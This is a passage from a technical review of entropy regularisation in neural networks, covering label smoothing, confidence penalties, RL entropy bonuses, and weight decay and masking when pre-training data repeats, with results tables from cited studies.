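A constant penalty acts from the start of training, when the model is still uncertain and has little to be overconfident about. Pereyra and colleagues wanted supervised training to converge quickly, with most of the regularisation near the end. They proposed either increasing β during training or applying the penalty only when the entropy is below a threshold Γ:

loss = −log q(y) + β × max(0, Γ − H(q))

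The printed formula for the thresholded confidence penalty has a minus sign before β, which would reward low entropy. With the sign corrected, the penalty applies only at positions where the entropy is below Γ. In the example with one observed token and a vocabulary of 50,000, the observed token's probability rises to 0.93 with a weight of 0.1 and a threshold of 1 nat, compared with 0.81 under the ordinary penalty.

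In the paper's initial experiments, the threshold sped up convergence, but the simpler version performed about as well in most cases, so the paper mainly uses that. A threshold also can't distinguish justified certainty from overconfidence. It turns the penalty off where the model is already uncertain and penalises confident predictions, including predictable word endings, where confidence is justified.

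### Implausible tokens

A common objection to both regularisers is that the uniform distribution describes the alternatives poorly. After "petting your", it gives the same probability to "cat" and a fragment of computer code. With smoothing of 0.1, a model that fits its training text closely gives a combined probability of about 0.1 to arbitrary tokens at each position. If 20 tokens are sampled from such a model, there is an 88% chance that at least one is arbitrary. The confidence penalty has the same fault, since its best solution for a single observed token also spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other tokens.

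Beam search avoids most of these tokens, but it can still end the text too early. For a vocabulary of 50,000, smoothing gives an immediate ending a probability of at least 0.000002 in a fully fitted model. A 30-token translation in which each token has a probability of 0.6 has a probability of only 0.0000002, so the empty translation scores higher.

Peters and Martins found this problem in real translation models by counting how often a model gave the empty string a higher probability than the translation found by beam search. For softmax models, label smoothing of 0.1 increased this rate in all six translation directions, including from 8% to 22% for German to English and from 4% to 47% for English to Romanian. The rate for unsmoothed entmax models was below 1%.

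The same smoothing lowered the expected calibration error in all six directions, from 0.146 to 0.078 for German to English. That measure considers only the most probable token, so it can improve while the rest of the distribution gets worse. Peters and Martins point out that stronger smoothing limits overconfidence in the top prediction but puts more probability on bad alternatives.

### Other baseline distributions

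One reply to this objection is to replace the uniform distribution in label smoothing with a better baseline r. The target becomes (1 − ε) times the one-hot target plus ε × r. A unigram baseline uses each token's overall frequency in the training text. If D makes up 0.1% of all tokens, smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives it a target probability of at least 0.0001, which is 50 times as much as a uniform baseline over 50,000 tokens would add. A rare code fragment gets much less than it would from the uniform baseline.

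Chorowski and Jaitly tested two such baselines on recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. The unigram version gave the correct character a probability of 0.95 and divided the rest in proportion to character frequency. The other gave it 0.9 and shared the rest among the characters up to two places before or after it in the transcript, since their network often skipped characters by mistake. Without a separate language model, the word error rate fell from 14.2% to 10.6% with the unigram baseline and 10.7% with the neighbouring characters. They did not test a uniform baseline, so the gain could come from smoothing in general.

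*Learn Spelling from Teachers* (2019), another speech-recognition study, does include that comparison. It reports a character error rate of 10.9% with uniform smoothing, a relative reduction of 4.4%, which implies about 11.4% without it. The raw unigram baseline raised the rate to 15.7% because its probabilities were too concentrated on common characters, while a flattened version lowered it to 10.0%. The best baseline was a separate language model, whose predictions, unlike unigram probabilities, depend on the preceding text.

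Another option is to smooth over complete sequences. *Semantic Label Smoothing for Sequence to Sequence Problems* (2020) does this with sequences from a large corpus that are well formed and close in meaning to the target. Spreading probability uniformly over all possible sequences would be useless, because almost all of them are nonsense.

These baselines weaken the connection to entropy. If the confidence penalty uses r instead of u, it becomes:

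KL(q‖r) = −H(q) − Σ q(i) log r(i)

The second term favours output distributions that put more probability on tokens that are likely under r. If r is peaked, the combined penalty can favour lower entropy. Meister and colleagues therefore call such regularisers indirect forms of entropy regularisation and leave them out of their experiments.

### Similarity between classes

Label smoothing may also discard useful information about which wrong answers are nearly right. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, examined the last internal layer of image classifiers. A class's logit depends on how close the image's representation in that layer is to a template for the class. Smoothing encourages each representation to be close to the correct class's template and equally far from all the others. Without smoothing, images of the same class formed broad clusters, with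 some images closer than others to a given wrong class. Classifiers trained with smoothing produced tight, evenly spaced clusters.

The loss showed up in distillation, where a small student network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger teacher. In a test on handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate of 0.59%, but its student had a higher one of 0.91%.

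Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between two logits carried about which of 600 training images was the input. The maximum possible was log 600, or 6.4 nats. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing. It ended only slightly above log 2, the amount needed to tell which of two classes the image belonged to.

If a network fits its training images perfectly under either regulariser, it gives "Audi" and "carrot" exactly the same probability when shown a BMW. This is a problem for Pereyra and colleagues' argument that the probabilities of wrong answers matter. Real networks share parameters between examples and seldom fit them perfectly, so they can keep some of the difference between the two probabilities.

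*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) responds by averaging a smoothed classifier's probabilities over all images in each class, and finds that the relations between classes remain. It also finds that the tighter clusters push similar classes further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. But Müller and colleagues were mainly concerned with differences between images of the same class, and an average over the class can't show whether those differences remain.

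Müller and colleagues give several reasons why their findings might not transfer to text. A translation model with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and 512 internal dimensions cannot place all its templates at equal distances from one another. Its next-token accuracy on training text was only about 80%, far from the perfect fit at which smoothing erases the most information. A student could also learn from its teacher's mistakes, with or without smoothing. Müller and colleagues found similarly tight clusters in a translation model but did not test distillation on it.

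Label smoothing of 0.1 reduced the translation model's expected calibration error from 0.056 to 0.019, about as much as a temperature of 1.13 did for the unsmoothed model. However, the smoothed model had a worse held-out loss than the unsmoothed one at every temperature tested, despite a better BLEU score.

### Smoothing when the top prediction is wrong

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, identify a different problem in the penalty ε × (z_y − z̄). It always applies to the observed label's logit, even when another label has a higher one. They split it into two sums:

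(ε/V) × Σ (z_y − zᵢ) over labels with lower logits

(ε/V) × Σ (z_y − zᵢ) over labels with higher logits

The sum over higher logits is negative, so widening a wrong label's lead makes the sum more negative and lowers the penalty. Zhou and colleagues call this error amplification. The complete loss still corrects mistakes, but smoothing weakens the correction. If the observed token has a probability of 0.3, an ordinary step raises its logit by 0.7, and a step with smoothing of 0.1 raises it by 0.6.

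MaxSup, an alternative to label smoothing, penalises the highest logit instead of the observed label's logit. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an image classifier was 74.21% accurate without smoothing, 75.91% with label smoothing and 76.12% with MaxSup. Keeping only the part of the smoothing penalty that concerns lower logits gave 75.98%, while keeping only the error-amplifying part reduced accuracy to 73.63%. The error-amplifying part therefore had little effect when combined with the rest.

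The issue could matter more for language models, because their top prediction often differs from the token that occurs, which isn't necessarily an error. If the model ranks "doctor" first and the text continues with "lawyer", MaxSup lowers the logit of "doctor", even though "doctor" may be the more likely continuation.

### Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often uses the same formula for another purpose. The training objective is the expected reward plus λ times the entropy of the model's output, where the second term is called an entropy bonus. The model learns from responses it generates, so it can't learn from a good response that it never samples. The bonus keeps the model sampling different responses, which is known as exploration. In training on fixed text, by contrast, higher entropy doesn't change which examples the model is trained on.

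This difference also affects the timing. As Pereyra and colleagues note, reinforcement learning needs the bonus to prevent early convergence. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, report that language models otherwise often become nearly deterministic in their output, which hinders exploration.

Shen (2025) proves in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* that for a softmax model, the size of the reward gradient is at most twice the entropy. When entropy approaches zero, so does the gradient, and learning stops whether or not the model has found the best response. Yet the ordinary entropy bonus, which works well in games and robotics, has brought little benefit to language models. Shen attributes this to the size of the vocabulary, V. The bonus pulls every token's probability towards 1/V, and almost all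 of those tokens are useless.

In a simulated task with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when only one or five were. Shen also derives a limit on how much the bonus can reduce the reward, which grows with response length and the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The limit is loose, since for a 1,000-token task with one correct response, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a λ of 0.002, it is 21.6, although a correct answer may earn a total reward of only 1.

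Shen's remedy resembles using a better baseline in label smoothing. It drops the least probable quarter or third of the vocabulary at each position, rescales the remaining probabilities and calculates the entropy bonus from those. It also adjusts λ during training to keep the entropy within a chosen range. Shen tested it on two language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, averaging their scores over six mathematics benchmarks. Compared with training without a bonus, the ordinary bonus raised the average scores by 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points, while the restricted version raised them by about 1.8 and 2.8. These scores may be somewhat inflated because Shen used the same benchmarks to choose the best version of each model. In a separate test, adjusting λ made responses shorter but hardly changed the scores, which suggests that most of the gain came from ignoring the least probable tokens.

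## Early experiments on entropy and performance

In 2017, Pereyra and colleagues tested label smoothing and the confidence penalty on six benchmarks covering images, speech, translation and language modelling. In 2020, Meister and colleagues searched across the whole family of regularisers and measured the entropy of each trained model. These two studies are the main early evidence for the claim that raising entropy improves generalisation.

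### The 2017 benchmarks

For the language-modelling test, Pereyra and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM with 66 million parameters on the Penn Treebank, a small corpus of news text. The LSTM is a kind of recurrent network that was standard before transformers. Training ran for 55 passes over the text with 65% dropout. They used validation data to choose the strength of each regulariser from a short list of values. The table gives their test results; higher is better for BLEU, and lower is better in all other rows.

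| Task and measure | Baseline | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| English–German translation without dropout, BLEU | 21.24 | 22.42 | 22.52 |
| English–German translation with dropout, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |
| Recognising speech sounds, error rate | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% |
| Transcribing read newspaper text, word error rate | 14.2% | 11.3% | 12.7% |
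| Handwritten digits, error rate | 1.28% | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| Small photographs, error rate | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% |

Only the language-modelling row reports held-out loss. The confidence penalty lowered it by 0.048 nats per word, and label smoothing lowered it by about half as much. Smoothing towards word frequencies instead of the uniform distribution gave a perplexity of 76.3. Randomly replacing words in the training targets, which has the same average gradient as label smoothing, gave 77.7.

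This directly supports the claim that penalising confidence helps a model predict new text, but the baseline figure came from an earlier paper, and Pereyra and colleagues reported no repeated runs for this task. They also did not fit a temperature to the baseline, so flatter output distributions alone might account for some or all of the gain.

The best weight for the confidence penalty was 2.0, which is hard to reconcile with the printed formula. With the standard vocabulary of 10,000 words, a model that gives every word the same probability has a loss and an entropy of 9.2 nats, so its penalised loss is 9.2 − 2 × 9.2 = −9.2. A model with a perplexity of 74.7 has a loss of 4.3 nats, and its penalised loss is lower than the uniform model's only if its entropy exceeds 6.8 nats, which would make it extremely underconfident. Pereyra and colleagues may have scaled the two terms differently in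 their code, and if so, their weights are not comparable with those in other studies.

The other rows show task scores, and the gains vary widely. Label smoothing cut word errors in transcription by a fifth. On the photographs, neither the confidence penalty nor dropout improved the score once the training set also included altered copies of the images.

The digit experiment gives a reason to doubt that peaked outputs harm generalisation. Nearly all the output probabilities of the baseline network, which was trained with dropout, were close to 0 or 1. Networks trained with the entropy regularisers had much smoother outputs, but their error rates were only 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points lower, with an uncertainty of 0.06 on each figure.

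### Overlap with dropout

For translation, Pereyra and colleagues used a smaller version of Google's production system, with about five million training sentence pairs. Without dropout, both regularisers added more than one BLEU point. Dropout alone added about two. With dropout, the confidence penalty added nothing measurable, while label smoothing added 0.11 points and its word-frequency version added 0.16. These gains are small but probably real, since the standard errors over five runs were between 0.02 and 0.04.

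*On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) found the same overlap in a transformer. The table gives its BLEU scores for English–German translation with two beam sizes. The beam size is the number of partial translations that beam search keeps at each step.

| Regularisation | Beam of 10 | Beam of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.03 | 22.90 |
| Label smoothing | 24.51 | 24.58 |
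| Dropout | 27.52 | 26.93 |
| Both | 27.65 | 27.68 |

With dropout, smoothing added only 0.13 points at the narrower beam but 0.75 at the wider one, mostly because it prevented the drop in performance that widening the beam caused in the dropout-only model.

That advantage with wide beams does not hold everywhere. In *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, Liang, Wang and Cao (2022) trained transformers with and without smoothing on four large translation tasks. With a beam of 4, smoothing changed BLEU by between −0.3 and +0.9 points. With a beam of 200, it made almost no difference on two tasks and lowered BLEU by about one point on the other two. They attribute the drop to a bias towards short outputs. Smoothing of 0.1 lowers the log-probability of each likely token by about 0.105, so the total reduction is larger for longer translations. They did not use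 length normalisation, a common correction that divides a translation's log-probability by its length.

However, entropy regularisation sometimes helps even when a network already uses dropout, as it did for the Penn Treebank and speech-sound networks. Both had little training data (only 3,512 recordings for the speech sounds), which may be why they had more to gain from further regularisation.

### Searching across the family

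Pereyra and colleagues tried only three strengths of the confidence penalty in translation. Meister and colleagues searched much more finely, varying both the type of regulariser (α) and its strength (β). They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting based on earlier results, and added a finer search over β for label smoothing and the confidence penalty. They left all other settings at recommended values and kept the version with the best validation BLEU from each training run.

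The table gives test BLEU for transformers on three tasks, with normalised entropy in brackets. WMT'14 is the largest of the datasets, and the French–English data are translated TED talks.

| Regulariser | WMT'14 German–English | IWSLT'14 German–English | TED French–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 (0.11) | 35.7 (0.10) | 35.2 (0.15) |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 31.3 (0.23) | 36.9 (0.18) | 36.5 (0.18) |
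| Label smoothing, tuned | 31.7 (0.38) | 37.2 (0.40) | 37.5 (0.47) |
| Confidence penalty, tuned | 31.6 (0.55) | 37.5 (0.81) | 37.4 (0.86) |
| Best α and β | 32.0 (0.47) | 37.5 (0.56) | 37.6 (0.37) |

Every regularised model beat its baseline. BLEU scores typically varied by less than 0.1 between random seeds, so chance cannot explain gains of one or two points, but it might explain some of the differences between tuned regularisers. The same was true for Japanese–English translation, where the best score rose from 13.8 to 16.2, and for a convolutional network, which improved from 33.2 to 34.8.

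These gains are in task score, and their size depends on the setup. The standard label smoothing of 0.1 added 1.2 points on IWSLT'14 but only 0.2 on the much larger WMT'14. *Sentence-wise Smooth Regularization for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2018) reports a gain of 0.32 points from label smoothing on IWSLT German–English translation. The comparison also favours entropy regularisation, because Meister and colleagues tuned it extensively but did not tune dropout or the other settings. More dropout might have produced some of the same improvement.

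The gains in summarisation were smaller. Meister and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a pre-trained text-generation model, to summarise news articles. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that a summary shares with a human-written one. The score rose from 40.5 without regularisation to 40.9 with either label smoothing or the confidence penalty, and to 40.8 with an intermediate regulariser. All three regularised models had a normalised entropy of 0.19 or 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the unregularised model.

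### The inverted U

In Meister and colleagues' experiments, BLEU rose with entropy up to a moderate level and then fell. The table shows average validation scores for their convolutional models on IWSLT'14, grouped by normalised entropy.

| Normalised entropy | Greedy decoding | Beam of 5 | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 32.8 | 34.3 | 26.0 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 33.6 | 35.0 | 15.2 |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 33.6 | 35.1 | 11.3 |
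| 0.6 to 0.75 | 33.4 | 34.9 | 5.1 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 33.1 | 34.6 | 1.5 |

The curve is shallow under beam search, with only 0.8 points between the best and worst groups. Even the models with the highest entropy did slightly better than those with the lowest.

Such high entropies cannot reflect good calibration. The best IWSLT'14 model that Meister and colleagues trained with a confidence penalty had a normalised entropy of 0.81. With a vocabulary of 10,000, that is about 7.5 nats, the entropy of a uniform choice among about 1,700 tokens. A well-calibrated model with that entropy would have a perplexity of about 1,700, while ordinary translation models of the period had perplexities of around 5, so this model was almost certainly very underconfident. It translated well because beam search mainly depends on good translations scoring higher than bad ones. Meister and colleagues describe low entropy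 as a sign of overfitting and suggest that regularisation brings models closer to the true probabilities, but they did not measure calibration.

### Entropy compared with the type of regulariser

Meister and colleagues concluded that a model's entropy matters more than how the model reached it, and suggested tuning for a target entropy. Their evidence is normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On IWSLT'14, it was about 0.25 between entropy and BLEU, but only 0.05 between α and BLEU.

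The gap is weaker evidence than it seems because entropy reflects both the type and the strength of the regulariser, while α describes only the type. A very weak regulariser has little effect whatever its α, so α alone could not predict BLEU well. A value of 0.25 also leaves most of the uncertainty about BLEU unexplained, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that entropy largely explains the variation in performance.

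The type of regulariser still mattered among models with similar entropy. Meister and colleagues found that α gave further information about BLEU once entropy was known (p < 0.05). BLEU began to fall at a lower entropy for regularisers close to label smoothing than for those close to the confidence penalty. The regularisers close to label smoothing were also harder to tune, because a narrower range of strengths came within 0.4 points of the best score.

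### Better translations, less probable references

Higher BLEU did not come with better held-out loss. Models with higher entropy often gave the human reference translations lower probability and generally ranked the reference words lower among possible next tokens. The drop in rank was smaller for regularisers close to the confidence penalty.

The same split between task score and held-out loss had already appeared in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. On English–German validation data, label smoothing of 0.1 improved BLEU from 25.3 to 25.8 but worsened perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92. Smoothing of 0.2 gave a BLEU of 25.7 and a perplexity of 5.47. The two measures normally improve together. *On the Discrepancy between Density Estimation and Sequence Generation* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.926 between log-likelihood and BLEU over the course of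 a transformer's training. Under entropy regularisation, therefore, a better task score is poor evidence of a lower held-out loss.

On the Penn Treebank, by contrast, perplexity improved. One plausible reason is that 55 passes over a small corpus had left the network overconfident, so flattening its predictions brought them closer to the true probabilities. The translation models learned from far more text and may have been less overconfident.

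Evidence suggests that translation models were not overconfident about whole sentences to begin with. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) took models trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss and compared pairs of random translations from a model with pairs by different human translators. For English–French, the average BLEU between paired translations was 44.5 for the humans and 28.6 for the model. The model therefore spread its probability over more varied sentences than human translators produce, although its probabilities for individual tokens were well calibrated.

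Smoothing worsens translation models' underconfidence in their best translations. Liang and colleagues added up the probabilities a model gave its 200 best translations of each sentence, then checked how often the human reference was among them. For English–German, the unsmoothed model gave these translations a combined probability of 0.097, but they included the reference 13.6% of the time. Smoothing left that frequency unchanged but cut the combined probability to 0.031.

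Wang and colleagues found overconfidence in individual tokens of generated translations. Smoothing reduced the expected calibration error of their dropout model from 20.75% to 14.26%, but raised BLEU by only 0.13. However, they judged tokens against a single reference translation, so a valid synonym could count as an error and make a model look more overconfident than it was.

### Likelihood relative to the chosen translation

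Meister and colleagues reply that beam search compares candidates with each other, so the reference's relative probability matters rather than its absolute probability. In their higher-entropy models, the reference's own probability fell, but it rose relative to that of the translation that beam search chose.

But flattening alone produces this effect. Suppose a model gives the reference word a probability of 0.1 and its chosen word 0.8, a ratio of one to eight. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the ratio to about one to three, without any further training or any change in how the model ranks the words. A higher relative likelihood therefore does not show that a model has become better at recognising good translations.

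The fall in average rank is not conclusive either. If one reference word in every hundred drops from 100th place to 1,100th, the average worsens by ten places, although beam search would probably have ignored that word either way. *DC-MBR* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that smoothing changed the ranks of reference words only slightly, with somewhat fewer near the top and somewhat more far down the list. BLEU can still improve despite such a change if the model's first choices improve elsewhere.

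### Random sampling and lower temperatures

Under random sampling, BLEU fell from 26.0 in the lowest-entropy group to 1.5 in the highest. Implausible tokens accumulate over a sentence, and each one disrupts the predictions after it. Neither study measured pass@N, so the results do not show whether higher entropy improves coverage over many samples. But at a BLEU of 1.5, samples share almost nothing with the reference, so drawing more would probably help little.

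Meister and colleagues suggest that a lower temperature could repair the damage, but they did not test this. Yan and colleagues tested it with a method that samples several translations and picks the one most similar to the others on average. They trained 45 English–German models using Meister and colleagues' family of regularisers. At the normal temperature, the correlation between a model's entropy and the quality of its output was −0.99. The table shows the effect of halving the temperature for models trained with different amounts of label smoothing, using ten samples per sentence. The scores come from BLEURT, a neural network that compares translations with references.

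| Label smoothing | Beam search | Sampling, temperature 1 | Sampling, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 63.8 | 68.8 |
| 0.1 | 64.2 | 41.0 | 67.9 |
| 0.2 | 64.9 | 24.0 | 68.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.6 | 17.1 | 68.3 |

The lower temperature repaired nearly all the damage because it removed most of the probability that smoothing had given to other tokens. For example, if a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary fits a single observed token exactly under smoothing of 0.1, halving the temperature cuts the combined probability of all the other tokens from 0.1 to about 0.0000004.

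In this experiment, however, the unsmoothed model scored highest in every column, including beam search. The comparison between sampling and beam search is less reliable because Yan and colleagues used BLEURT both to choose among the samples and to score the result.

### Separating entropy from its side effects

Each point on the inverted U is a separately trained network. The regulariser changed each network's gradients and what it learned, as well as its entropy, so the curve cannot show that entropy itself caused the improvement.

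Greedy BLEU rose from 32.8 to 33.6 between the lowest-entropy group and the next. A change of temperature alone could not have caused this rise, so training with the regularisers must also have changed which tokens ranked first, as it did in Chorowski and Jaitly's speech recogniser.

Müller and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of entropy by changing the temperature of translation models after training. Raising the temperature of a model trained without label smoothing slightly improved its BLEU under beam search, but not enough to match a model trained with smoothing. Changing the smoothed model's temperature lowered its BLEU. Flatter outputs therefore account for part of smoothing's gain under beam search, and the rest comes from what smoothing changed during training.

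## Repeated pre-training data and the regularisers used against it

The language model in the 2017 experiments made 55 passes over its training text, whereas large language models have mostly made about one pass over theirs. If every batch is new, the model's loss on it before the update is a held-out loss, and memorising a passage helps only if the passage appears again. The case for entropy regularisation in pre-training therefore depends on how much of the text repeats.

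### When each text appears once

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text. For the runs that made a single pass, a standard formula predicts the final held-out loss:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The formula has no term for overfitting, but it accounts for 99.8% of the variation across 60 single-pass runs with the usual weight decay of 0.1.

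Raising the weight decay to 1.0 increased the single-pass loss at every compute budget. For a model with 250 million parameters trained once on 6 billion tokens, the fitted formulas give an increase of about 0.15 nats. Training for a single pass causes little overfitting, so strong regularisation mostly hinders learning.

But developers can't always avoid repetition. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. Specialised text is even scarcer, and developers often repeat their best data on purpose.

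A single pass is also a poor option when data is scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a held-out loss of 5.30 nats after one pass over 100 million tokens, or only about 380 updates. The same architecture reached 3.34 nats with 16 passes and strong weight decay.

### Training on 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go when data is fixed and compute is unlimited. They restricted most of their models to 200 million tokens of web text. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, more passes over the data kept lowering a 300-million-parameter model's training loss, but its held-out loss eventually rose. Even with the number of passes tuned for each model size, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

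They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

The best weight decay for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, every increase in model size lowered the held-out loss. The fitted curve gives a loss of about 3.47 nats for the largest model and approaches 3.43 as model size grows without limit, compared with 3.75 for the best model at the usual weight decay. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe would need 2.09 times as much data to match their largest model.

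However, stronger weight decay did not help when an existing model with 3 billion parameters was trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text.

Averaging the logits of several independently trained models reduced the loss further. For models with 300 million parameters, the loss approached 3.34 as the number of models grew. It approached 3.27 when each model was trained with half the weight decay and twice as many passes over the data, even though this made each model more overfit. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfit models learn different features of the data.

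Averaging the models' logits also helps because it flattens predictions only where the models disagree, which label smoothing cannot do. If one model gives token C a probability of 0.99 and another gives token D 0.99, averaging their logits gives each token 0.5. If both models favour C, the average stays sharp. However, all the models learn from the same text, so averaging preserves any overconfidence they share.

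### How weight decay limits the logits

Weight decay acts on the weights rather than the output distribution. At each update, the common optimiser AdamW multiplies every weight subject to decay by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, and then takes its usual step. Logits that could otherwise grow without limit stop growing when this shrinkage cancels the gradient step.

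In plain gradient descent, decay has the same effect as adding a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. Suppose only C and D can follow a context, and a single weight g, used nowhere else, sets the gap between their logits. If C follows the context n times and D never does, the total loss is:

n × log(1 + e^(−g)) + (c/2) × g²

The constant c sets the strength of the decay. The loss is lowest when n/(1 + e^g) = c × g. The table gives the solutions for c = 0.1, next to the limit that label smoothing of 0.1 imposes.

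| Times C followed the context | Probability of C, weight decay | Entropy, weight decay (nats) | Probability of C, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

In this example, weight decay allows more certainty as evidence accumulates, while label smoothing imposes the same limit however often C has occurred. More passes over the same text don't raise the certainty that weight decay allows, because the decay also acts on every pass. This suits repeated data, since rereading a sentence provides no new evidence.

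A real network shares its weights between contexts, and AdamW rescales the gradients, so the balance is less neat. Many language models also normalise their final internal vector to a roughly fixed size, which leaves the output layer's weights to set the range of the logits. If no logit can exceed another by more than G, the highest possible probability is:

1/(1 + (V − 1) × e^(−G))

With a vocabulary of 32,000, if the largest and smallest logits differ by at most G, the highest probability a token can have is 0.99 when G is 15 and 0.41 when G is 10. A limit on the spread of the logits therefore sets a minimum entropy. In their study of label smoothing, Huang and colleagues link such a minimum to the model's hidden size, the number of entries in its internal vectors. Weight decay in earlier layers mainly changes what the network can represent, so its effect on entropy is harder to predict.

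Weight decay values from different studies aren't directly comparable, because the shrinkage per update also depends on the learning rate. At the peak learning rate, the best weight decay for Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter model shrank the weights by 0.48% per update, while Lovelace and colleagues' "strong" setting of 1.0 shrank them by 0.02%.

### The cost of repetition

To model repeated data, Lovelace and colleagues counted all the tokens processed, including repeats, in D and added an overfitting penalty. Its simplest version is:

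penalty = P × R × N/U

R is the number of passes after the first, U is the number of unique tokens, and P is a fitted coefficient. The penalty is zero for a single pass and grows with model size. A more flexible version fits better and shows that each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the last.

| Weight decay | Overfitting coefficient P | Fitted minimum loss E (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
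| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty coefficient by about 70%, while switching to a more heavily filtered corpus changed it by only 5%. For a 250-million-parameter model that makes 16 passes over 100 million tokens, the simplest version of the formula predicts a penalty of 0.86 nats at a weight decay of 0.1 and 0.27 at 1.0. With the other terms added, including the higher minimum loss under strong weight decay, the predicted losses are 3.94 and 3.42. Strong weight decay therefore gives a much lower loss here, although it gives a higher loss in a single pass.

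Lovelace and colleagues tested this trade-off by training the configurations recommended under their law for 250 million unique tokens. At the largest compute budget, the best configuration with a weight decay of 0.1 was a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two passes, which reached a perplexity of 23.1. With a weight decay of 1.0, the best configuration was a 1-billion-parameter model trained for six passes, which reached a perplexity of 20.3, or 0.13 nats less loss.

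The law also implies that, beyond a certain compute budget, developers should train larger models for fewer passes. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended the opposite in 2023. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff's group took from another group's experiments, and found that refitting those constants to the 2023 study's own runs reversed its recommendation.

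### Hiding part of the input

Xu and colleagues tested whether random masking helps when added to strong weight decay. They were prompted by earlier findings that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting text from left to right, handle repeated data better. The table gives held-out losses in nats for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

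| Training | Left-to-right model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| Strong weight decay and masked inputs | 3.40 | Not tested |

Strong weight decay removed the diffusion model's advantage over the left-to-right model, although the diffusion model's reported loss is an upper bound on its true loss. Some of the left-to-right model's improvement came from tuning the learning rate, whereas only the weight decay changed in the diffusion model.

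In the masked version, the model processes each training sequence twice, once intact and once with a random share of its tokens, between 0 and 50%, replaced by a mask symbol. The model predicts the next token in both copies, and the training loss is the loss on the intact copy plus 0.4 times the loss on the masked copy. After training, the model generates text in the ordinary way.

Masking lowered the held-out loss at all five model sizes and for every random seed. The average gain rose from 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion, where the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. The gains on code were similar, at 0.008 to 0.020 nats. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would score 50%.

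Xu and colleagues argue that masking discourages the model from relying on details specific to one context. The "petting your" example from the Forking experiments shows how this could work. With "petting" hidden, the model sees only a masked token followed by "your", a context that occurs with many continuations. Masking thus makes the empirical distribution less peaked and, unlike label smoothing, doesn't add arbitrary tokens to the target.

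The largest gains at individual tokens fit this explanation. They often occurred where a common token followed unusual text, such as a rare name or a mixture of scripts.

### Entropy-guided token dropout

Wang and colleagues found that heavy repetition mainly damaged their model's predictions of uncertain tokens. Accuracy peaked after about 50 of the 180 passes over the data, then fell sharply. They then designed a more selective kind of masking.

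Their method, entropy-guided token dropout, chooses which input tokens to hide in three steps:

1. Before the repeated training begins, the base model calculates an entropy for each token in the scarce dataset. The half with the lowest entropy become eligible for masking.
2. At each training step, the method draws a masking rate at random between zero and a maximum, and hides each eligible token with that probability. An average of all the vocabulary's input vectors takes the hidden token's place.
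3. The maximum rate starts near zero and rises along an S-shaped curve, so that masking becomes strong at about the time when ordinary training would start to overfit.

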